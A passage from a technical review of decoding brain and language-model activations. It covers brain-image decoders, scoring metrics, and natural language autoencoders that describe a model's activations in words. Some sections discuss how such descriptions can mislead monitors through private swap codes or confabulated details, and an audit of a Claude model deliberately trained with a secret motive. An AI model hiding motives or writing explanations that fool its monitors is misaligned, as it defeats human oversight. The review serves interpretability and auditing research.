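*NSD-Imagery* (2025) provides another test for decoders trained on NSD. The same eight people viewed or imagined a small set of pictures, including simple patterns and natural scenes, and also responded to words. The table gives pairwise identification accuracy for several decoders that Feng and colleagues compare on these scans. The first column gives their reported scores on ordinary NSD test photographs, where available. MindEye1 is the predecessor of MindEye2.

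| Decoder | NSD photographs, CLIP | Seen in NSD-Imagery, CLIP | Seen in NSD-Imagery, AlexNet layer 5 | Imagined, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 77.0% | 43.0% | 39.3% | 40.1% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 91.5% | 58.3% | 72.8% | 54.1% |
| MindEye1 | 94.1% | 65.3% | 80.8% | 54.7% |
| NeuroAdapter | 91.0% | 70.5% | 78.5% | 60.0% |
| iCNN | not reported | 49.0% | 81.4% | 41.7% |

All four decoders with an NSD score did much worse on the new pictures, even when the person was looking at them. The set is small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, and scores below 50% probably reflect the particular pictures used. But human judges also did poorly with the reconstructions from Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder. They matched them to the right pictures no better than chance, whether the participant had seen or imagined the pictures, according to *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026),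 a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images.

The result for iCNN depends heavily on the score. For pictures that people saw, it came first when scored on AlexNet's fifth layer but was at chance on CLIP. iCNN reconstructs images by matching the features of VGG19, an object classifier much like AlexNet, whereas Brain-Diffuser uses CLIP. Each score may therefore favour decoders built on similar features. A simpler explanation also fits the ranking: iCNN is better at preserving shapes, and the diffusion decoders are better at preserving meaning. These scores alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

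## Language models as decoders of activations

A decoder can also produce words. A language model is a network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers now use such models to describe the activations of other language models in plain English. The stimulus is then a text, and the prior is what the describing model has learned about language and the world. If an activation encodes only that the text concerns Korean royal history, the describing model can easily supply the name of a king from its prior.

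### The describing model's own knowledge

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether one language model's descriptions of another's activations convey anything beyond the input text and what the describing model, or verbalizer, already knows. They studied two methods. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into the computation of a verbalizer that has not been trained for the task, while LIT trains the verbalizer to answer questions about the activations of a whole layer.

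A common benchmark for these methods consists of factual questions about something in the input, such as a country's currency. Li and colleagues gave the verbalizer the input text and the question, but no activations. With the language model Llama 3.1, average accuracy was 64%, the same as for LIT and higher than the 38% for Patchscopes. With a second model, Ministral, accuracy was 68% from the text alone, compared with 61% for LIT. A verbalizer that reads "United States" can answer "dollar" without another model's activations, so a high score on this benchmark can't show that it has read the target's knowledge.

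They also trained a separate network to reconstruct the input text from one layer's activations and had an ordinary language model answer the questions from the reconstructed text. The average was again about 64%. LIT may therefore work similarly, by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues trained the target on biographies of invented people that the verbalizer had never seen. In one version, each person's attributes fit what the name suggests. A second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and a third used fantasy names and attributes. The table gives the accuracy for country of origin.

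| Biographies | Text alone | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Attributes shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Fantasy names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT did well only when a name was enough for a good guess. After the shuffling, the verbalizers' answers fit the original attributes better than the attributes the target model had learned.

The verbalizers may have scored zero because the activations didn't contain the answers. In a larger version of the fantasy test, a linear classifier trained on the activations got only 18% to 38% right, although each attribute had at most ten possible answers. Li and colleagues got clearer evidence from the reverse experiment, in which they trained the verbalizer on the fantasy people and applied it to activations from a target that had not been trained on them. LIT gave the "correct" answer in 12% to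 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Some of these were probably lucky guesses from a short list, but the answers must have come from the verbalizer because the target had never encountered the list.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, added a check that doesn't require anyone to know what an activation contains. A second model has to rebuild the activation from the description. They developed the method at Anthropic, mainly to study the company's Claude models. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like this:

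1. The target model processes a text, and researchers record its activation at one layer and one token.
2. The verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the target, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token. It writes a description of at most a few hundred tokens.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the recorded layer, reads only the description and outputs an estimate of the activation.
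4. Training reduces the squared distance between the estimate and the recorded activation. The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to better estimates.

Untrained copies produce nonsense because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked another Claude model to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text, and first trained both copies on the resulting summaries. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to this initial style. In early runs without the summaries, the descriptions sometimes became garbled even though the reconstructions improved.

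They report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE). With *h* for the recorded activation, ĥ for the estimate and h̄ for the mean of all activations,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. The summaries alone gave about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the mean would give.

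Reconstructing activations from their descriptions is a much stricter test of the descriptions than fluency. The reconstructor receives only the description, so a well-written text that would suit any activation can't raise the fraction of variance explained (FVE) above zero. By the data processing inequality, the descriptions must contain at least as much information about the activations as the reconstructions do.

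But the test doesn't require the descriptions to be true. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this with a simple argument. Suppose the verbalizer *V* always writes "trademark" when it should write "copyright", and vice versa, and the reconstructor *A* has learned to reverse the swap. If σ stands for the swap, then

(A ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = A ∘ V

Every reconstruction and the FVE stay the same, but the descriptions mislead anyone who reads them literally. The same is true of any consistent rewording that the reconstructor can undo.

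The initial summaries and the style penalty make it unlikely that the descriptions are written entirely in a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because these changes preserve false claims. For example, a description that names the wrong king of the right dynasty reads naturally and still directs the reconstructor to roughly the right activation.

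Denamganaï cites an experiment in which an NLA started from deliberately implausible summaries. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, but judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the normal NLA's.

### Confabulated details

A confabulation is a specific claim in a description that the source text doesn't support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied confabulations by having a smaller Claude model split the descriptions into claims and check each one against the text. General claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention.

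They then deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting related false claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both effects were too noisy to identify individual false claims. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although one might expect training to remove them if true claims help more.

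*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) replaced specific claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. In a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, this noticeably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of claims. The true share is probably higher, since a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, reconstruction worked after paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend mostly on the gist. Linear classifiers also recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as accurately as the gist. The verbalizer probably supplied many details that were missing from the activation.

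Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. In their tests, recurring claims were more likely to be true. But recurrence isn't independent confirmation, because the same verbalizer could make the same error from the same gist at each token, such as naming the wrong king.

These checks only work for claims about the input text, which the researchers already have. NLAs are attractive for their claims about what the target is doing with the text, but the researchers have nothing comparable to check those claims against.

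### Steering the target with an edited description

One way to test a claim about the target's processing is to change that processing and see whether the target's behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and also changed related words such as "carrot" and "habit". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then scaled the difference and added it to the target's activation at the line break.

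This worked about half the time, and the new ending was "mouse" about as often as "house". Some of the other completions were odd or incoherent. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same replacement did work consistently in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

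Adding a "mouse" direction might only make the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it must have done more than make a mentioned word more likely. The behaviour was fragile and couldn't be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface.

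Both experiments show that the reconstructor connects some words to directions in the activation that affect the target's behavior, but they don't confirm the rest of the description. The edited rabbit description also contained "Wearing my white jacket", which Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives as an example of an invented detail.

### Better reconstruction with more unsupported claims

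In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three openly available language models and tracked how the descriptions changed. They combined the share of unsupported or contradicted claims and the number of writing defects into one index, each measured relative to its starting value. The index rose with the FVE (correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models).

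Any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate strongly, so these figures don't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation. The index also seems to have risen mainly because the writing got worse. Descriptions from late in training had 0.7 to 1.0 more defects on average than those from the start, roughly double the number or more. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose by at most 11 percentage points, which isn't far from the finding of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that the rate stayed flat in Claude.

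The share of unfounded claims is more worrying than the trend. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76% to 93% of the claims that Lek and colleagues could assess were unsupported or contradicted. One of their Qwen examples comes from a text that gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name, but it gave three wrong names.

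A description can be right about the activation even when the text doesn't support it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a case in which an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, and the descriptions had mentioned Russian well before the text gave any plausible reason to. A check against the text alone could count those mentions as confabulation, even though the model did go on to answer in Russian. Three invented surnames are hard to defend in the same way.

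The descriptions nevertheless became more informative. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that give opposite answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" for the question of who lent it. A separate language model chose between the two answers after reading only one text's description. The main score compares the probability the model assigned to the correct answer after reading the matching text's description with the probability it assigned to that same answer after reading the other text's description. This score rose from 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4 nats.

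Most of that increase came from how badly the other text's description misled the judge. Because each question has only two answers, this part of the score grows very quickly as the judge becomes more confident. The improvement over having no description, which is the usable information for this judge, is easier to interpret. Answering a two-way question takes one bit, and the descriptions supplied 0.27 to 0.42 bits at the start of training and 0.45 to 0.71 bits later. The descriptions gained information specific to the input even though most of their checkable claims were unsupported.

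### What the average leaves out

Lek and colleagues also identify a gap in the reward itself. NLAs scale activations and estimates to length 1. If *h* is the activation and *u* the estimate, then

‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2h·u

The reconstructor has to give the same estimate, *u*, for every activation that fits a description. If the mean of these activations is μ, the average error is 2 − 2μ·*u*. The best *u* points in the same direction as μ, which gives an error of 2 − 2‖μ‖. The reward therefore depends only on the mean of these activations.

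Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The mean is zero, so the best possible error without a description is 2. A description that correctly says "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, so it carries one bit of information. But right and left also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer's score does not improve. The purple car example showed the same weakness of squared error in image decoders.

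Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points somewhere between right and up, "horizontal" now helps it choose between them. The reward sums the denoising errors over many noise levels, which approximates a lower bound on how probable the true activation is given the description. In the example, "horizontal" earns a reward of about one bit.

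The table compares Flow-NLA with the standard method. Classification accuracy measures how well a judge who sees only the description can answer questions about properties of the text such as its topic, tense and sentiment.

| Target model | Method | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
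| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

The descriptions were about as useful and clearly less confabulated, though most of the claims were still unsupported. It isn't clear why the new reward helped. The argument about averages shows that the standard reward misses some useful information, but it doesn't show that the standard reward encourages false claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward could also favour unsupported wording, and Denamganaï's relabelling argument applies equally to it.

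### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to calling these texts explanations, because the reconstruction score depends on whether a description picks out the right activation, even if it is wrong about what the activation does. Their example is a description with two claims, that the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. If so, the second could be false or missing without affecting the score.

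They read the deletion experiment the same way. If the score tracked truth, a false claim that is on topic should add no more to it than a false claim that is off topic. The reconstructor evidently responds to how close a claim is to the subject. The deleted claims were all about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any claims about the target's processing.

This criticism is sound for the score but weaker against the steering experiments, which didn't rely on the score. Šekrst and Geld reply that changing "rewarded" to "penalized" may have acted like an extra instruction, and that the result doesn't establish that the original state was a belief about rewards. They are right, but the experiment still links that part of the description to the target's choice.

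Denamganaï measured the difference between identifying and explaining by asking judges to pick the one true statement about a conversation from a set of nine, using only the NLA's description. On a scale where 0% is the result with shuffled evidence and 100% is perfect, the scores for Qwen were 58% to 74% when the false statements came from other conversations. When the false statements were copies of the true one with one or two details changed, a language model acting as judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same judge scored 92% to 100% when it was given the conversation itself instead of the description.

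The conversation alone determined every answer in that test, so descriptions could not have improved on it. Denamganaï therefore added a question that the conversation doesn't settle, which was whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, and established the correct answer by running the model again without the hint. A linear classifier found this information in the activations of both models, but the verbalizer's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

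Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found a similar gap in ordinary use. An AI agent had to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Access to an NLA didn't improve its predictions over reading the transcript alone. The cause appeared explicitly in the NLA's output for only 0.6% of the changes that did alter the behaviour.

NLAs have done better with models that researchers trained to hide something. Anthropic tested them on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a secret motive. An automated auditor found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA, compared with less than 3% without one. However, the NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the model with the secret motive, so it may have drawn on what it learned in training instead of the activation. The auditor can use the verbalizer's output either way, but this possibility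 makes the result weaker evidence that the activation encodes the motive.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment that largely avoids this problem. Researchers gave the same text to versions of one model, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. A single verbalizer, trained only on the original model, produced three different answers for three versions. The text and the verbalizer were the same each time, so the differences must have come from the activations.

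### How far the comparison with images goes

Naming the wrong king from the right dynasty is the same kind of error as reconstructing the right giraffe with the wrong spots. In both cases the signal supplies the general subject and the prior supplies plausible details, and a good overall score doesn't show which parts came from which. Some systems also share the two-part design of the brain decoders. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) fits an adapter that converts one model's activations into inputs for a different language model, which writes the answer. Experiments with the two parts suggest that the adapter supplies the facts about the input, while further training of the second model mainly improves how it does the task.

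Reconstructing an image from retinal activity is meant to recover the stimulus, whereas researchers who decode a language model's activations already have the input text. A verbalizer that accurately repeats that text is therefore of little use, because its description may reveal nothing about the model.

Researchers can check a reconstructed image by running it through the original network, which didn't learn to accommodate the decoder's mistakes, but an NLA's reconstructor trains alongside the verbalizer, so it can learn what a false claim usually indicates. Dingeto demonstrated this with artificial texts whose content was known exactly. The pairs of models consistently developed false wordings that their reconstructions depended on, and most of that dependence disappeared with a reconstructor that hadn't trained with the verbalizer. Denamganaï tried a comparable swap on the published Qwen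 NLA and found no similar loss, so such private codes probably don't explain its errors.

Verbalizers also differ from image decoders in how they express uncertainty. An image decoder trained on squared error blurs whatever it can't determine. A verbalizer could similarly write "a Korean king" instead of a specific name, but the reconstructor may do just as well with the name, and training doesn't reward the more cautious wording. However, a reader can check a text's claims one by one, which is harder to do with a picture.

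### Recovering the text or training the target

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, make the verbalizer's guesses easier to see. Their system first reconstructs the source text from the activation, and a separate language model then answers questions about that text. Compared with the best existing method, it recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and up to 9.3 points more of the details. Comparing the reconstructed text with the original shows where an error entered. But the approach focuses on information about the input, which Li and colleagues consider the least useful kind.

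Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead. During training, small linear classifiers read one of its layers and have to predict chosen facts about the text, such as which words it contains. Their error, with a weight *w*, adds to the usual error in predicting text:

total loss = language-model loss + w × classifier loss

The target then learns to keep those facts in a form that a simple classifier can read. In the experiments with artificial texts, new verbalizers trained on such a target stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the false codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small real language model, the share of correctly stated words rose from 6% to 44%. A new linear classifier read the same activations better than the verbalizer did. It could also help check the verbalizer's claims. Given one true and one false claim, it ranked the true one higher 96% of the time,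 compared with 82% for the ordinary model.

This only helps with facts that someone chose in advance, and developers have to build it into the target's training. If a target learned to keep certain words readable, finding them in its activations is weak evidence of what an ordinary model would have encoded. It also doesn't show that the target uses them. When Dingeto altered the activations at that layer, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

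## How reconstruction scores reward the prior

Researchers usually judge reconstructed images by a few average scores. *See Through Their Minds* (2024) lists eight common in work on brain scans: pixel correlation, SSIM and six scores that use pretrained image networks such as AlexNet and CLIP. A decoder can do well on most of them while using little information from the neural activity.

### Comparing pixels

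A decoder that receives no signal minimizes its average squared error by always outputting the mean image, which is a grey blur. A decoder's squared error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the error of the mean image.

Pixel correlation ignores overall brightness and contrast and measures how well the light and dark areas line up. The mean image can also score well on it, because many photographs are brighter at the top. Suppose such a shared pattern accounts for 10% of the variance within a typical photograph (an invented figure). The mean image then has a correlation of √0.1, or about 0.32, with that photograph. Brain-Diffuser's score of 0.31 for one NSD participant would be easier to interpret if the score of the mean NSD image were known.

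With μ for the mean brightness in a window, σ² for the variance and σ_xy for the covariance between the images, the SSIM score for one window is

SSIM = (2μ_xμ_y + C₁)/(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁) × (2σ_xy + C₂)/(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)

C₁ and C₂ keep the fractions stable when the other terms are tiny. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, C₁ is usually 0.0001 and C₂ is usually 0.0009.

These constants favour smooth images. In a window of plain sky with a standard deviation of 0.01, a flat reconstruction has no covariance with the original, yet the second fraction is 0.0009/0.0010 = 0.9. Adding unrelated texture with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the reconstruction would reduce the fraction to 0.08. In a window full of leaves, with a standard deviation of 0.2, both reconstructions would score about 0.02. A decoder with no information about what the picture shows therefore scores best by keeping its output smooth.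 MS-SSIM compares contrast and pattern in the same way, so it has the same weakness.

SSIM and pixel correlation can disagree badly, as they did when five decoders reconstructed pictures that people imagined. Feng and colleagues list the automated scores, and *Seeing Without Seeing* gives the results for human judges.

| Decoder | Pixel correlation | SSIM | CLIP identification | Human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
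| iCNN | 0.108 | 0.340 | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| MindEye1 | 0.086 | 0.349 | 54.7% | 73.0% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 0.064 | 0.401 | 54.1% | 74.0% |
| MindEye2 | 0.036 | 0.414 | 50.8% | 57.0% |
| Takagi and Nishimoto | −0.006 | 0.455 | 40.1% | 52.9% |

SSIM ranks these decoders in the reverse order of pixel correlation. Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder has the best SSIM, although its pictures don't correlate with the targets and human judges did no better than chance. The set of pictures is small, and NeuroAdapter is an exception because it scores low on both measures. Still, a reconstruction can have a high SSIM without resembling its target.

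### Realism costs accuracy

Sharp, realistic pictures often have worse pixel scores than blurry ones. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proved that this problem extends beyond particular scores. The paper defines distortion as the average dissimilarity between the output and the original, and perceptual quality as how closely the distribution of outputs matches that of real images, regardless of whether each output resembles its original. If *d* is the total variation distance between the two distributions, an ideal judge can tell outputs from real images with probability ½ + ½*d*, which is chance when *d* = 0.

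Each level of distortion limits how realistic a decoder's outputs can be. Allowing more distortion can't make this limit worse, because it can only add decoders to choose from. A decoder already at the limit can become more accurate only by becoming less realistic, and vice versa, while a decoder far from the limit can improve in both respects.

The proof covers any distortion measure, including SSIM and differences between network features, as long as the signal leaves some uncertainty about the image. Blau and Michaeli found that the conflict tends to be milder for measures that capture similarity of meaning.

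For squared error, they also proved that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum error. Drawing a random sample from the posterior always achieves perfect realism with exactly twice the minimum error, although another method can often achieve it with less. The table applies this to pixel 2 in the earlier two-pixel example, where the cell responds only to pixel 1. An output counts as realistic if its values vary as the real pixel's do.

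| Output for pixel 2 | Error, pixel correlation 0.9 | Error, pixel correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 0.352 | 0.928 |
| Most accurate realistic output | 0.390 | 1.463 |
| Random sample from the posterior | 0.704 | 1.856 |
| Always the mean, ignoring the cell | 1 | 1 |
| Random real value, ignoring the cell | 2 | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.9, raising the contrast of the best estimate makes it realistic and adds little error. Every realistic output has a larger error than the mean when the correlation is 0.3, even if it makes the best possible use of the cell's response. Making the output realistic therefore adds the most error when the signal is weak, which is also when the prior contributes most of the picture.

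*An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes an extension that also limits the mutual information between the original and the reconstruction. For a fixed number of bits, requiring realistic reconstructions can raise the lowest achievable error but can't reduce it.

### Two baselines without neurons

In *STSBENCH*, Trepka, Xia and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,244 neurons in MT and MST, two motion-sensitive areas of the macaque brain, while the animals watched short natural videos. They trained a diffusion model to reconstruct the first frame of each video from these recordings. They also trained one on existing recordings from V4, an area more sensitive to shape and colour.

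They compared the results with two baselines. One uses the mean image as the reconstruction of every test image, and the other uses different images from the test set. The table also includes their linear decoder. Better reconstructions have a higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and a lower LPIPS, which here compares AlexNet features.

| Output | MT/MST, PSNR | MT/MST, LPIPS | V4, PSNR | V4, LPIPS |
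|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean image | 11.3 | 0.873 | 12.2 | 0.912 |
| Other test images | 9.8 | 0.751 | 9.3 | 0.690 |
| Linear decoder | 14.8 | 0.820 | 13.3 | 0.920 |
| Diffusion decoder | 14.2 | 0.668 | 10.6 | 0.589 |

The two baselines, the mean image and a randomly chosen real image, match the two extremes in Blau and Michaeli's theory for a decoder with no signal. The mean image has the lowest possible squared error, and the random image is perfectly realistic. In theory the random image has twice the squared error of the mean image, a difference of 3 decibels. The measured difference was 2.9 decibels for V4 but only 1.5 decibels for MT/MST, where the test set contained 40 videos.

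The V4 neurons evidently do help the diffusion decoder. Its reconstructions score 1.3 decibels higher in PSNR than the other test images, which are equally realistic, and they also do better on LPIPS. Their PSNR is lower than the mean image's, so that comparison alone would make it look as if the decoder learned nothing from the neurons.

The mean image is too hard a baseline here. If the neurons explain a fraction *f* of the images' variance, the best estimate has 1 − *f* times the mean image's error. A random sample from the posterior has twice that, 2(1 − *f*), so it beats the mean image only if *f* is more than one half. The linear decoder's PSNR for V4 implies that *f* is about 23%. A posterior sample based on the same information would have about 1.5 times the mean image's error, and the diffusion decoder had about 1.4 times. In MT/MST, the diffusion decoder did much better than this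 calculation predicts. It may have used information that the linear decoder missed, or its pictures may have varied less than real frames.

The mean image is much too weak a baseline for LPIPS, where lower scores are better. In V4, unrelated photographs score 0.690 and the mean image 0.912, so a decoder could improve greatly on the mean image just by producing sharp pictures. The linear decoder has the best PSNR in both areas, so it clearly uses the neurons, but its LPIPS is worse than that of unrelated images. This may be partly because its output is only 32 pixels wide.

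The mean image is therefore the right reference for squared error and PSNR when testing whether the neurons improve the best estimate. Other test images are the right reference for LPIPS, and for the squared error of a decoder that produces realistic pictures. They are also needed for raw similarity between CLIP vectors, since two unrelated photographs usually have a similarity well above zero. Both baselines are needed for SSIM, because it can score a smooth picture higher than a realistic one.

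### Identification by category

Identification accuracy has a known chance level. *MindEye2* (2024) uses a common version with 1,000 test photographs. It compares each photograph's features with those of its own reconstruction and with those of each of the other 999 reconstructions. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the photograph's own reconstruction is more similar. Reconstructions unrelated to the photographs have an expected score of 50%, however realistic they look.

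Scores well above 50% therefore require some information about the stimulus, but possibly very little. Shirakawa and colleagues calculated the score for a decoder that recovers only the category. Suppose the test set has *k* equally large categories:

1. A randomly chosen competitor comes from the same category with probability 1/*k*. The decoder knows nothing that distinguishes the two pictures, so it is right half the time.
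2. The competitor comes from a different category with probability 1 − 1/*k*. The decoder is then right with probability *q*.

Adding the two cases gives

accuracy = 0.5/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)*q*

If the decoder always gets the category right (*q* = 1), its accuracy is 75% with two categories and 95% with ten, even though it has no information about the particular picture beyond its category. With 40 categories, roughly the number of clusters in NSD, its accuracy is 98.75%. That is higher than the CLIP scores of all the decoders compared earlier on ordinary NSD photographs, which ranged from 77.0% to 94.1%. Those scores therefore can't rule out that the decoders recovered only categories, though they don't show that either.

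Even an unreliable category decoder scores well. The decoder in the earlier example, which picks the right one of 40 categories half the time and so extracts only 1.7 bits, would score about 74%.

In a small test set of *n* pictures split evenly into *k* categories, the chance of a same-category competitor is (*n*/*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1), because a picture can't compete with itself. The automated scores in *NSD-Imagery* use six simple patterns and six natural scenes. A decoder that could only tell patterns from scenes would score 77% on these 12 pictures, which is higher than the best CLIP score for pictures that people actually saw, about 70%.

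Adding candidates makes the test harder, but using similar candidates matters more. Kamitani and Shirakawa give the example of choosing the target from 100 candidates, where a genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1%. A success would multiply the odds that the reconstruction is genuine by 90. But the 1% figure assumes that the spurious decoder can't identify even the target's category. If the candidates came evenly from 40 categories, a decoder that identified only the category would succeed about 40% of the time, and the factor would fall from 90 to about 2.

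*Reconstructing the Mind's Eye* (2023), the MindEye1 paper, reports a much more convincing result. The candidates were 982 NSD photographs, including more than a dozen of zebras, and the features decoded from one participant's scans matched the right one 93.2% of the time. Knowing only which of 40 equal-sized categories the photograph belonged to would give about 4%, so the scans must have contained far more than the category. The result doesn't extend to the finished pictures, because the test used only the decoded features.

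### When the scoring network resembles the decoder

Identification can also favour a decoder that uses the same features it is scored on. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe pictures generated only from decoded CLIP features. Identification accuracy in CLIP's feature space was about 75%, but pixel correlation was near chance. They conclude that the CLIP score mainly confirms that the method is consistent with itself.

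The scores may depend on CLIP's own features, but they could also come from pictures with the right subject and the wrong layout. Scoring the pictures with an unrelated image network would help separate these explanations. If that network also identified the pictures well, their success would be less likely to depend on CLIP's features.

### Human judges

People's ratings have a different weakness, because raters favor natural-looking pictures. One remedy is to have them choose between two reconstructions that the same decoder made from different scans. Both should look equally natural, so realism gives neither an advantage. *NSD-Imagery* and *MIRAGE* (Kneeland, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of comparison.

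Human and automated choices can still disagree sharply. *Seeing Without Seeing* points out that iCNN's reconstructions of imagined pictures score 66% with human judges and 42% with CLIP, where chance is 50% for both. Only the human score includes pictures based on single words, but they don't explain the gap, since the human score would be about 68% without them.

CLIP may be a poor judge of these images. iCNN tends to preserve shapes, which people can match even when the picture has no recognisable subject. Human judges also scored higher than CLIP for the other four decoders, by 6 to 20 percentage points. A study that reported only one of these tests could therefore reach a very different conclusion about the same decoder. Human judging still has the category problem, because someone choosing between a giraffe and a kitchen can choose correctly from the category alone.

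### Choosing a score

Blau and Michaeli recommend reporting one measure of accuracy and one of realism. That makes sense for restoring photographs, where people want a picture that looks good. When a reconstruction is used as evidence about neurons, the realism score reflects the image generator rather than the neurons, and the accuracy score has to measure the information that the neurons are claimed to encode.

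| Question | Suitable score | Result without any signal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the neurons help predict brightness at each point? | Squared error relative to the mean image | No improvement |
| Does a realistic picture share visual features with the stimulus? | LPIPS relative to other test images | No improvement |
| Does the picture show the right kind of thing? | Identification among different categories, using features the decoder wasn't built on | 50% for pairs |
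| Does it show this particular giraffe? | Identification among pictures of giraffes | 50% for pairs |
| Can people match it to the stimulus? | Human choice between outputs of the same decoder | 50% |
| Does it look like a photograph? | Realism rating | Possibly perfect |

In *AVID* (2026), people imagined scenes from spoken descriptions, and many different pictures could fit each description. A faithful reconstruction of what someone imagined could therefore differ at almost every pixel from the image used for scoring, so pixel correlation is only a rough reference in this experiment.

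## Controls that separate neural signal from prior

Controls can help determine how much of a reconstruction depends on the neurons, which even a well-chosen score doesn't show. They change one part of the procedure, such as the response, the prior or the stimuli, and leave the rest alone.

### Null inputs

Researchers can give a trained decoder the wrong response and see how far the score falls. *Seeing Without Seeing* proposes this drop as a measure called neural dependence:

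Λ = E[S(r)] − E[S(r_null)]

Here S(r) is how well the reconstruction from response *r* matches the target, and r_null is a response from another trial. The target, the decoder and the generator's random seed are the same for both responses. In the between-trial version, r_null is the response to any other stimulus, and in the within-category version, that stimulus must come from the same category as the target.

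Suppose there are four test photographs, two of giraffes and two of kitchens, and similarity is scored from 0 to 1. Decoder A extracts only the category, so it always draws the same giraffe or the same kitchen. Each picture scores 0.8 against both photographs in the right category and 0.3 against the other two. Decoder B also extracts some of the layout, so each of its pictures scores 0.9 against the right photograph, 0.7 against the other one in the same category, and 0.3 against the remaining two.

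| | Decoder A | Decoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the real response | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Score with any other trial's response | 0.47 | 0.43 |
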